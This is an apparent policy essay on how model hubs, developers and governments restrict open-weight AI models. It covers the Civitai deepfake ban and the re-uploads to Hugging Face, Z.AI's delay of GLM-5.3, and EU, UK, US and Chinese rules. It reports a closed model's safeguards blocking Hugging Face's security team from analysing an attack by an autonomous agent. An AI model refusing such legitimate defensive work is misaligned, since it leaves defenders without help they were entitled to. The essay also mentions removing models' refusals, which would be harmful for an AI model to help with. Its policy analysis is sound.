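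The ban removed at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. This is consistent with an earlier count by Hawkins and colleagues, who found about 34,400 models tagged "Celebrity" by December 2024, when people were uploading almost 2,400 a month. Five more months at that rate would bring the total to about 46,400, and some models of real people lacked the tag.

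### Where the removed models went

Users began organising an archive on Discord, a chat platform, earlier in May, after Civitai said that pressure from payment processors would force it to change its rules. They had a group ready to save copies by the time the ban was announced. They shared a program that uploaded Civitai models to Hugging Face in batches. In July, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models there.

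Most of the re-uploaded models had generic names such as "LORA" or "Test model", and their pages did not reveal whom they depicted, so someone searching Hugging Face for an actress would not have found them. The archivists ran a separate website where users could enter a model's name, old Civitai address or SHA-256 hash and get sample pictures and a link to the Hugging Face copy. The copies met all four conditions of availability for people who knew about this site, but largely failed the second for everyone else.

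The archivists' reliance on hashes also made the models easy to trace. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had recorded the hashes of models that Civitai later deleted. 404 Media found the copies by searching the archive site for entries from their spreadsheet. Hugging Face could have checked the files on its servers against the same list and found every exact copy, including any that the archive site did not index. If uploaders had altered the files to avoid detection, users could no longer have used the original hashes to look up models or confirm that copies were genuine.

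Hugging Face did not appear to carry out such a search. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the models were still available more than a week after 404 Media's article. Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had examined. By 24 July, Hugging Face had removed some of them but had not suspended the most prolific uploaders, and other models from the same accounts remained online. A spokeswoman said the company's team was always working to identify content that broke its rules and encouraged people to report it. She did not answer questions about whether the company proactively searched for such models.

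The 5,000 copies are about a tenth of the models Civitai removed, but the ban did not necessarily eliminate the rest. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, point out that people may have kept models on their own machines, shared them privately or posted them on other platforms. Archivists also had reason to save the most popular models first, so the tenth that reappeared could account for much more than a tenth of the demand. There appears to be no published comparison of downloads of models of real people across all platforms before and after the ban, so the share of users who gave up is unknown.

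Some moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that in July 2025 Tensor.Art announced "temporary" restrictions on models for making pornography or depicting celebrities. It had also come under pressure from payment processors. Restrictions seem harder to avoid when several platforms face the same pressure, because users who switch soon encounter them again.

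Wang and colleagues studied displacement from Civitai a year later, covering models for all kinds of harmful uses. Only 935 of their 23,947 models depicted real people, so their results provide little evidence about the ban announced in May. They focused on CivArchive, a site set up to preserve access to models that Civitai and other hubs had removed. It lists models and links to copies stored elsewhere, often on Hugging Face, and publishes no content policy or procedure for requesting removals. Of the 8,318 harmful models they found on CivArchive, 997 had been on Civitai but were no longer available there.

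The 997 models are 11.99 per cent of those on CivArchive. The paper's abstract applies the same percentage to all 23,947 models, but 997 is 4 per cent of that total. Neither percentage shows how well removal works, which would have required knowing how many harmful models Civitai removed in total, including those that never reappeared.

They also found many copies on CivArchive dated 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, and concluded that the new policy may have influenced which platform developers chose. The timing supports some link, but every model on CivArchive comes from another hub, and so many arriving on one day looks more like a bulk import by archivists than thousands of separate decisions by developers.

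The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, falling from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the April policy had little effect on new uploads. However, they last updated their data in May 2026, so both counts omit models that Civitai removed before the researchers recorded them. The counts therefore don't measure how many people tried to upload such models.

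Displacement also weakens monitoring. After the ban, a search for Civitai's "Celebrity" tag would have returned almost nothing while thousands of copies sat on another hub under meaningless names. The archivists' index partly made up for this loss, because researchers can use the same index that users need to find unlabelled files. It would not help researchers find files that people exchange in private chats.

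### Holding back GLM-5.3 for two weeks

In the cases of GPT-4chan and Civitai, the platforms restricted models that people had already copied. Z.AI acted before release. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Z.AI wanted to strengthen the model's safeguards first and published the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August. During those two weeks the weights did not meet even the first condition of availability, so copies could reach other hubs only if somebody leaked them.

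Z.AI's own test results suggest that caution was warranted. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. CAISI's independent result for GLM-5.2 was fairly close to Z.AI's. On CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, slightly better than two leading closed models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It remained behind both at exploiting flaws.

According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026), Z.AI also says that the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. The benefit of the delay depends partly on how many of these flaws developers had fixed by 28 August, which the totals do not show. The two-week delay is short compared with the time policymakers have to act, which is about four months. It is long enough for a well-staffed project to fix a serious flaw, but many small projects depend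 on a few volunteers.

Z.AI kept some influence after publication through its licence, which requires companies that run the model for customers and earn more than a set amount to pass a Z.AI security review. This is a sensible way to reach large inference hosts, because they are easy to identify and have contracts and reputations to protect. The requirement does not cover people who run the model themselves. Cornelißen gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum memory for that, or only about 2.3 bits for each of the model's 744 billion weights. Ordinary home computers don't have that much memory, but a small company or a criminal group could rent a server that does.

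Nobody has published an estimate of how much harm the delay prevented, and the delay depended entirely on Z.AI's willingness to wait. A hub could impose a similar delay by holding back an upload while security researchers tested it, but reviewing more than 100,000 new models a month this way would be impossible. It would be more practical to apply the rule only to the few developers whose models are close to the frontier, though they could publish elsewhere, as Mistral did with its torrents.

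### Judging what a model is for

A model is harder to moderate than a photograph, which a moderator can judge by looking at it, because a model both stores content, such as a learned likeness of a person, and is a tool that people can use in ways its maker never considered.

Testing a model's outputs is a limited way to distinguish specialised models from general-purpose ones. Wang and colleagues gave the same harmful prompts to 170 of the specialised models they had identified and to 18 ordinary base models, and an AI system rated how harmful the pictures were on a scale from 1 to 5. The specialised models averaged 3.12 and the base models 3.07. On prompts that matched their advertised purpose, the specialised models averaged 3.42, or 3.49 when the testers added the words that activate their special training. Because a base model can already make much of the same material, a test strict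 enough to catch the specialised models would probably also catch many general-purpose ones.

Moderators therefore depend heavily on what uploaders write. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify models from their descriptions, about 88 per cent of the harmful labels it assigned matched human judgement. That is accurate enough to choose which models a person should examine, but a hub that used it to remove files automatically would wrongly remove many lawful models. Uploaders can also disguise or omit what they write. The researchers found 66 models with disguised names, such as "M*rder", and the Civitai archivists left their descriptions blank.

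Some model makers use moderation against one another. Four developers filled the pages of 12 models with 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases that had nothing to do with the models. They described the text as protection against theft. If somebody copied a page to a strictly censored platform, the platform's filters might remove the copy. Automated filtering of descriptions can therefore remove a model for reasons unrelated to what the model does.

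Hubs automatically scan files for some dangers. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, notes that Hugging Face works with the company Protect AI to check models for malicious code. These scans protect people who download a model, but not people it might be used against. For other harms, Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a more discretionary approach, in which the company weighs the tensions in each context and discusses them with its community. Such discussion suits an unusual case like GPT-4chan, but it is too slow for thousands of deepfake models that all raise the same question.

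### Private rules and a change of owner

Platform companies write their own rules, and their customers and business partners can influence them more than the public does. Payment processors, for example, effectively decided that Civitai could no longer host harmless portraits of politicians. The processors had good reason to avoid sexual deepfakes but no obvious reason to consider the value of satire, and artists who objected had no way to appeal to them.

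Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without consent, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, but 404 Media found in July 2025 that its rules did not explicitly prohibit models of real people. Moderators therefore have to decide whether a nameless file that can produce both innocent and explicit pictures counts as sexual content. The policy also lets the company act against content outside the listed categories as new problems emerge. ConductAtlas points out that this clause sets no notice period or time limit for appeals, which creates uncertainty for companies whose products rely on models stored there. Hugging Face itself handles users' complaints about its decisions.

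In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train and run large models, and it publishes its own open-weight models. It will therefore gain commercially when people run more open-weight models, and could have less reason to support measures that reduce downloads. It will also control the rankings and rules that apply to competing models. But a large company has more money for moderation and more to lose from a scandal. No evidence yet shows which of these incentives will matter most.

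The purchase also matters for monitoring, because it would give Hugging Face's internal download logs to a company that competes with many of the developers whose models those logs cover.

### A proportionality test for two models

A measure is proportionate if its expected reduction of harm justifies its cost to legitimate use and a weaker measure would not do. Suppose a hub considers removing a model, which would turn away lawful users and misusers in equal proportion. Let p, h and d be the share of users who misuse the model, the harm each does and the share of them who would switch, as in the earlier threshold N*, and let c be the average cost to a lawful user, including the trouble of finding an alternative. Removal does more good than harm if

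p × h × (1 − d) > (1 − p) × c

The number of users does not appear, because a more popular model has more lawful users as well as more misusers. It mattered for N* because that measure had a fixed cost. Much of the cost of removal grows with the number of lawful users, so a high download count makes the decision more important but does not make removal more justified.

If each misuser does $1,000 of harm and each lawful user loses $10, the result depends heavily on substitutes:

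| Share of misusers who switch (d) | Removal is worthwhile if misusers exceed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% of users |
| 50% | 2% of users |
| 95% | 17% of users |

The first case is a model made to depict one real woman without her consent. Nobody has measured p for such models, but it is probably high, since any sexual image of her made with the model would be a misuse. If half of the model's users misuse it, removal passes the test even when 95 per cent of them find another copy. Weaker measures do not solve the problem, because a warning does not stop someone who wants the pictures, the forum link still works after the model is excluded from search, and gating lets the uploader control access.

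Removal also does little harm to lawful users, since few of them need that particular file. But two of the re-uploaded models that 404 Media found depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might want those for satire. A hub could allow models when the person depicted agrees, and review political satire separately, instead of adopting Civitai's complete ban. Sharing a removed file's hash would then be proportionate too, because it makes switching harder and produces almost no false matches. The hub should close the account of anyone who keeps re-uploading banned files, but check what else the account contains before deleting everything.

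The answer is different for a capable general model that somebody has altered to stop it refusing requests. If 1 per cent of its users misuse it, removal fails even if only half of them would switch to another model. The true share is probably much higher, since similar models are plentiful and easy to make. Hash sharing hardly helps, because a new version made from the same base model has a different hash.

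Milder measures are easier to justify here. A hub could require the uploader to name the base model and describe what they changed, and could leave the altered version out of its recommendations. The makers of programs that run models locally could leave it out of their built-in catalogues. A security researcher could still find and download it, but doing so would take a few extra minutes.

Rare but catastrophic misuse could change this result. If one user in 100,000 would do $10 million of harm, the expected harm is $100 per user. If half of the misusers switched, removal would prevent $50 of harm per user, well above the $10 cost to a lawful user. If 95 per cent switched, it would prevent only $5. However, the one-copy objection applies here, so a single hub that removes the model after release will probably do little to stop the people most able to cause such harm. The developer has a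 better chance of stopping them by withholding the weights while no other copy is available, as Z.AI did for two weeks.

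## Who can require monitoring or restrict distribution

Z.AI chose to hold back GLM-5.3, and payment companies did much to push Civitai into its ban. A government that doesn't want to depend on voluntary restraint or commercial pressure has to regulate someone under its jurisdiction, who could be the developer, the person who modifies the model, the hub, the inference host or the user. The European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and China have each chosen different targets, and much of what the United States and China propose was still unsettled in December 2026.

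### Developers and modifiers under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, usually the company that developed it. Offering weights for download can count as placing a model on the EU market, even if the download is free. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers are exempt from the first two duties, but not the others, if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use.

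Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as open-source if it limits a model to research or requires companies above a certain size to obtain separate permission. Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3, which includes a security review for large hosts, would probably not qualify, even though anyone can download the weights.

The open-source exemption does not apply at all to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must test it, including with adversarial methods, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), citing Epoch AI, puts the largest training runs for released Chinese models at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold. Developers who offer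 these models in the EU can't use the exemption unless they rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria listed in Annex XIII. These include the number of registered end users and the model's reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. NTIA had suggested the same figure, for entities of any kind, as a possible cut-off for "widely available". A company with customer accounts can count its registered users, but people who download weights don't register with the developer. For an open-weight model, the Commission would have to estimate reach from download counts, derivatives and the records of inference hosts, all of which have flaws.

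Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, such an order would remove the official copies but not those held by others.

Developers can already monitor the ecosystem as part of complying with EU rules. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models suggests several ways to follow a systemic-risk model after release, including watching software repositories, public forums and social media for patterns of use. This comes close to what GitHub proposed, but it is one option among several and applies only to the few developers with systemic-risk models.

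Most people who modify a model do not take on a provider's obligations. Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10²⁴. Removing that model's safeguards in ten minutes on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, about one eleven-millionth of the threshold.

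The rule spares thousands of hobbyists from paperwork meant for large companies. But its threshold is based on effort, and removing a model's refusals takes so little that almost everyone who made the altered models counted by Sokhansanj and 10a Labs would fall below it. They could still have duties if they built an application, because the open-source exemption for AI systems does not apply to prohibited or high-risk uses, or to the rules on disclosing synthetic content.

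### Hubs under the Digital Services Act

A hub that stores files for its users is a hosting service under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022. The law applies to any hub that offers its service in the EU, wherever the company is based. A host is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, but once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the material or disable access. Article 16 requires every host to let people report content electronically. A notice gives the host knowledge of illegal material if it is precise and well founded enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis. A host that removes something must tell the uploader why.

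This procedure works only for illegal files, and whether a model is illegal depends on other European or national law. A model made to depict a real woman in sexual images might be illegal in some member states. A language model that no longer refuses requests probably isn't, because owning or sharing one is generally lawful even if some of its possible outputs are not. So for most altered models, the hub must consider a notice but can decide what to do under its own rules.

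Article 8 prohibits imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. A national law requiring every hub to test each new upload for descent from a dangerous base model would probably breach it. The article doesn't prevent a hub from searching voluntarily, and under Article 7 a host does not lose its protection from liability merely because it investigates in good faith.

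Authorities can also order a host to remove or block specific content. In a 2019 case about a defamatory Facebook post, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a court can order a host to remove identical copies of material the court has found illegal, and equivalent versions if the host does not have to judge each one for itself. That reasoning supports an order to block a file by its SHA-256 hash. Hugging Face could have checked files this way against Wagner and Cetinic's list. The ruling offers weaker support for blocking quantised or merged versions, because the host would have to compare the weights and decide how similar they must be to count as equivalent.

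Article 8 does not prevent regulators, universities or journalists from collecting public model pages and counting derivatives, but data protection law constrains them because account names and download logs can identify people. Researchers have no general right to a hub's internal logs. The Act gives approved researchers access to data only from platforms that the Commission has designated as very large, for which the threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. A specialised hub could dominate the distribution of model weights without reaching that threshold.

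### The British offence and its testing defence

The British government's Crime and Policing Bill of February 2025 has a much narrower target. It would create an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers electronic information as well as programs, so it can include a LoRA adapter. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025, and the House of Lords was still examining it at the end of that year. If the bill becomes law, prosecutors can use the new offence only after the relevant section comes into force.

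The ban on possession applies to people who train a model privately and never upload it, whom hub monitoring cannot reach. Police who find the file on a computer would not need to show that its owner had used it. But the words "made or adapted" exclude ordinary image models that an offender could misuse, so prosecutors would have to prove what a file was made or adapted to do. A suggestive name or a folder of training images would help them prove this, but it would be harder with a nameless file like those the Civitai archivists uploaded.

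The offence also creates a problem for people trying to prevent the harm, because testing whether a model can make abuse images may produce some, and making or holding them is already a crime. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for this ability under set conditions, and would give those testers a defence. Other researchers would still have to judge models by their descriptions, as Hawkins and colleagues did.

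The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services on which users share content to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material. A model hub with many British users probably falls under it. The Act targets illegal content, so, like the European rules, it offers little basis for restricting an altered language model that is lawful to share.

### The United States after the 2023 order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, ending the policy that NTIA's report had supported. The revocation also ended the order's requirement that the Commerce Department make companies report large training runs and who held the resulting weights. The procedure in NTIA's report was only ever a recommendation.

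In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration was more favorable to open models. It let developers decide whether to publish weights, said the federal government should create a supportive environment for open models, and assigned NTIA to bring companies together to encourage smaller firms to adopt them. It kept security testing, asking CAISI to evaluate leading models, including Chinese ones, but dropped the mechanism for imposing restrictions based on the results.

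Other laws apply only indirectly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the weights are open. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove an intimate image published without consent within 48 hours of a request from the person depicted. It covers images, including deepfakes, but not the models that make them, so a woman could have the pictures removed while the adapter trained on her face stayed online.

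Any American licensing system for weights would also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that such a system should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a less obvious case because a person who reads them learns almost nothing, although researchers do publish them so that others can study and build on their work.

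### Where export controls can act

Export controls are the strongest tool the US government has used against AI models so far, but it used them on closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make Fable 5 and Mythos 5 available to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. Commerce never published the letters containing its instructions.

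It could do this because Anthropic ran the models and could stop. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a step that many users depend on and few companies control. On the way from a training run to a user, three steps fit that description fairly well:

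- *Before publication*, the developer holds the only copy, and one order to one company can keep it there.
- *At inference hosts*, a few companies serve many of the people who cannot run a large model themselves.
- *In the supply of advanced chips*, a few companies make the hardware needed to train the largest models or to serve them to many customers.

Copies published on other sites weaken a hub's ability to restrict distribution, as Civitai's ban showed. American law is another obstacle. The Export Administration Regulations generally do not apply to technology and software published without restriction, so a model that is already free to download is largely exempt from them.

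The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule took the same approach. It required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world, with a presumption of refusal outside a short list of allies. It also covered closed weights trained abroad on American chips, through a provision on foreign-made products. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would stop enforcing the rule. However, the National Law Review notes that the rule remains in the regulations, so officials could start enforcing it again without a new rulemaking. In its July 2026 regulatory plan, Commerce promised a replacement by 30 September, to take effect without prior public comment.

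U.S. export controls would not stop an American company from downloading a Chinese model such as GLM-5.3, because they govern what leaves the country.

### Restricting Chinese models in the United States

Commerce's authority over information technology supply chains is better suited to incoming technology. The department used it in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Officials could forbid American cloud companies to host specific Chinese models, but they would find it much harder to stop individuals from downloading free files. The emergency powers law behind this authority exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A court would also have to settle whether weights count as informational materials.

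The US government has so far mostly restricted its own use of Chinese models. A Department of Homeland Security order keeps DeepSeek off federal civilian systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China proposed barring Chinese models from all federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping agencies from spending cybersecurity grants on them. Most private companies could still use the models under these recommendations.

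The first finding in the chairmen's report, which is relevant to GitHub's argument, is that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, "but much of that use is hard to track" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). One group of the report's recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". The investigators spent seven months on the question and could ask companies directly. Counts of public downloads would not have shown that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its flagship proprietary model on a base from Moonshot AI, or that DoorDash had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.

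Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office discussed requiring US companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese AI models they use, according to Reuters' report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The requirement was meant to discourage use through publicity, without new restrictions. It was unclear whether the plan had gained support, and officials had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies at the time of the report.

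Disclosure would help monitoring by filling a gap in the download figures. But a rule that covered only Chinese models would select them by country of origin, which is a poor proxy for how dangerous a model is. Airbnb said that it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through approved American providers to keep its data separate. This reduces the risk that customer data reach China, but it does not rule out hidden flaws in the weights, which the House report lists among its concerns.

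In September 2026 Congress also advanced a milder bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Any bill that has not become law lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, so the two Republicans behind the House report will lose their chairmanships. Democrats may well take up the same issue, but Lau and colleagues found the direction of the new majority's AI policy unclear.

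### The case against a ban

Industry objections are mainly about cost and the usefulness of open models for defence. In December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that many industries benefit from them, partly through lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The alliance's members sell products that can run on such models, so they would bear some of the cost of a ban.

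The best-known example from cyber defence involves Hugging Face. In the summer of 2026 an autonomous AI agent attacked the company's systems with tens of thousands of automated actions. Its security team first tried to analyse the attack with a leading American closed model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team switched to a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 optimised for Nvidia hardware. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said open models let the company analyse the attack "without asking anyone's permission", according to ECNS, a Chinese state news agency. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, cited the incident as a reason not to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely.

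The example shows that a model's refusal at the wrong moment can hurt a defender, and that running a model on the defender's own servers avoids the problem. It is weaker evidence against restrictions in general. A closed model with a less restricted service for verified security teams might have worked as well, and Anthropic already offers Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work. Attackers can also use GLM-5.2 on the same terms as Hugging Face, and the company that reported the example distributes the model.

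Restrictions on closed models may push users towards open ones. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, describes growing interest in Chinese open models after the June order, and reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June 2026. The order came in mid-June, so it can explain at most a small part of that fall, and price probably explains more.

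A more basic difficulty is that a "ban" on open-weight models could refer to at least four rules. A government could forbid its own developers to publish weights, hubs to store them, companies to use them in products, or people to possess them. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

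The first rule is the easiest to enforce, but it does nothing about foreign models. The second leads people to move copies to other sites. The third works on large companies with lawyers and auditors, if officials can find out which models those companies run. The fourth would require searching private computers, which is hard to justify except for models as narrow and harmful as those in the British bill. Sovereignty complicates all four, because a country without a leading developer of its own may prefer a downloaded Chinese model to an American service that the US government can cut off by sending a letter.

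### China's licences for the largest models

Chinese companies now publish most of the leading open-weight models, so a Chinese rule could affect supply more than any Western one. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, both open and closed. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Stanford scholar Graham Webster noted that withdrawing a model already released would have no practical effect. He expected that if anything really changed, companies would withhold or alter models before release.

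On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. For restricted ones, exporters would need a licence. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, they include the weights, source code and architecture of any model that meets at least one of three conditions:

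- training used at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, and the largest are at about a fifth of it. Four exceed the second, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The third is the broadest and the hardest to predict. A model could qualify through its overall performance, safety, training efficiency or "global call volume" (how much people use it through services), so a Chinese model could need a licence partly because it is popular. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and the choice of body affects which models qualify. DeepSeek is the clear leader on OpenRouter, according to Dawn, but that platform covers only part of the market.

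The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size threshold as applying to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger security or the economy. Akin treats model size and training on important data as separate grounds for control, as does the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), which works from the Chinese text. On their reading, a smaller model trained on important data can be controlled even if the data never leave China.

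The route by which a restricted model goes abroad also changes its treatment. The ministry explained the differences in answers that the Chinese technology site IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprinted:

| Route abroad for a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or lightweight version on a device | Outside the controls |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Export, but automatic licensing may apply |
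| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs a licence |
| New release of open weights | Export, but automatic licensing applies |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The treatment of open weights is surprisingly lenient. A developer would get a licence almost automatically to publish a model, which lets anyone in the world keep a permanent copy, while installing the same model for one foreign bank could require a full application. The ministry presents this as support for open source, and China has gained influence as the main supplier of open models. Requiring a licence also gives officials a record of what companies plan to publish and a chance to start refusing licences. The leniency does not extend to technology in the prohibited class, such as AI that generates and disguises malicious code for attacks on critical systems.

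Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. The requirement covers transfers of ownership, licences to foreign users and sales of Chinese companies that own the technology to foreign buyers. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier catalogue revision that included such an interim system, and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. If that is accurate, registration took less than a week and did not prevent either company's releases or licensing.

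Of the measures in the four jurisdictions, this registration comes closest to compulsory monitoring of distribution. Unlike the monitoring GitHub had in mind, it takes place before release and gives officials no information about who downloads a model afterwards. The data also go to a government that has not said it will share them. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry's spokesperson as saying that the rules will encourage open-source development, but companies that depend on Chinese models cannot see how the ministry uses the register.

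The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal.

Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, published by Bloomberg in November, reported that developers had already changed what they release. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 before publishing it, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba presented its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. The draft export ban is a plausible cause, but not the only one. Z.AI had delayed GLM-5.3 two months before the draft appeared, and by April Alibaba had kept an earlier top model closed, apparently for business reasons. The companies also had evidence of misuse to consider. In October,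 the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

### One model abroad, with a mirror at home

Suppose a Chinese company published a large language model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone in a third country removed its refusals and posted the altered model on a hub there. A second hub, in the regulator's territory, stores a mirror of the altered model, and a local inference host offers it to customers. The table compares what each regime could do about this case.

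| Regime | Developer and modifier | Hub abroad | Mirror and inference host at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Systemic-risk duties for the developer if it offers the model in the EU; normally none for the modifier | Must handle notices if it serves the EU | Must handle notices, but need remove only illegal content; the inference host may have transparency duties |
| UK | No general duty | Online Safety Act duties if it has enough British users | The same duties for the mirror; few for a lawful general model |
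| US | No federal duty to keep the weights private | None under export controls | No general ban; limits on government use |
| China | The developer registers new exports of listed technology; already public weights fall outside the draft | Authorities can have foreign services blocked | A host serving the Chinese public must meet content rules, and many must pass a security assessment |

In the EU, the most promising target is the original developer. The Commission could ask the company how it tested the model against the removal of safeguards, which might improve the next release, but the hub could still lawfully keep the mirror. The United States has even fewer powers that apply to the mirror. Because the base model is Chinese, the Commerce Department could try to use its supply-chain powers against the inference host, but it would have to show that the altered, American-hosted copy still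 involves the Chinese company in a way the law covers.

China has the tightest control over which models people there can use, because its 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to companies that offer models to the public, and its authorities routinely block foreign sites. European and British courts can also order sites blocked, but only in serious cases. In China, as elsewhere, people who already have the weights can still run them at home.

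If the file were instead an image model made to produce child abuse images, the British offence, once in force, would cover the modifier, anyone in the country who supplied the file and anyone who knowingly kept a copy. In the EU, a notice would oblige both hubs to remove the model wherever the law treats the model itself as illegal. American federal law punishes people who make or share such images, but its reach over a model that has not yet made any is less clear. In this case the local mirror is easier to deal with than the copy abroad, and its hash could help investigators find that copy.
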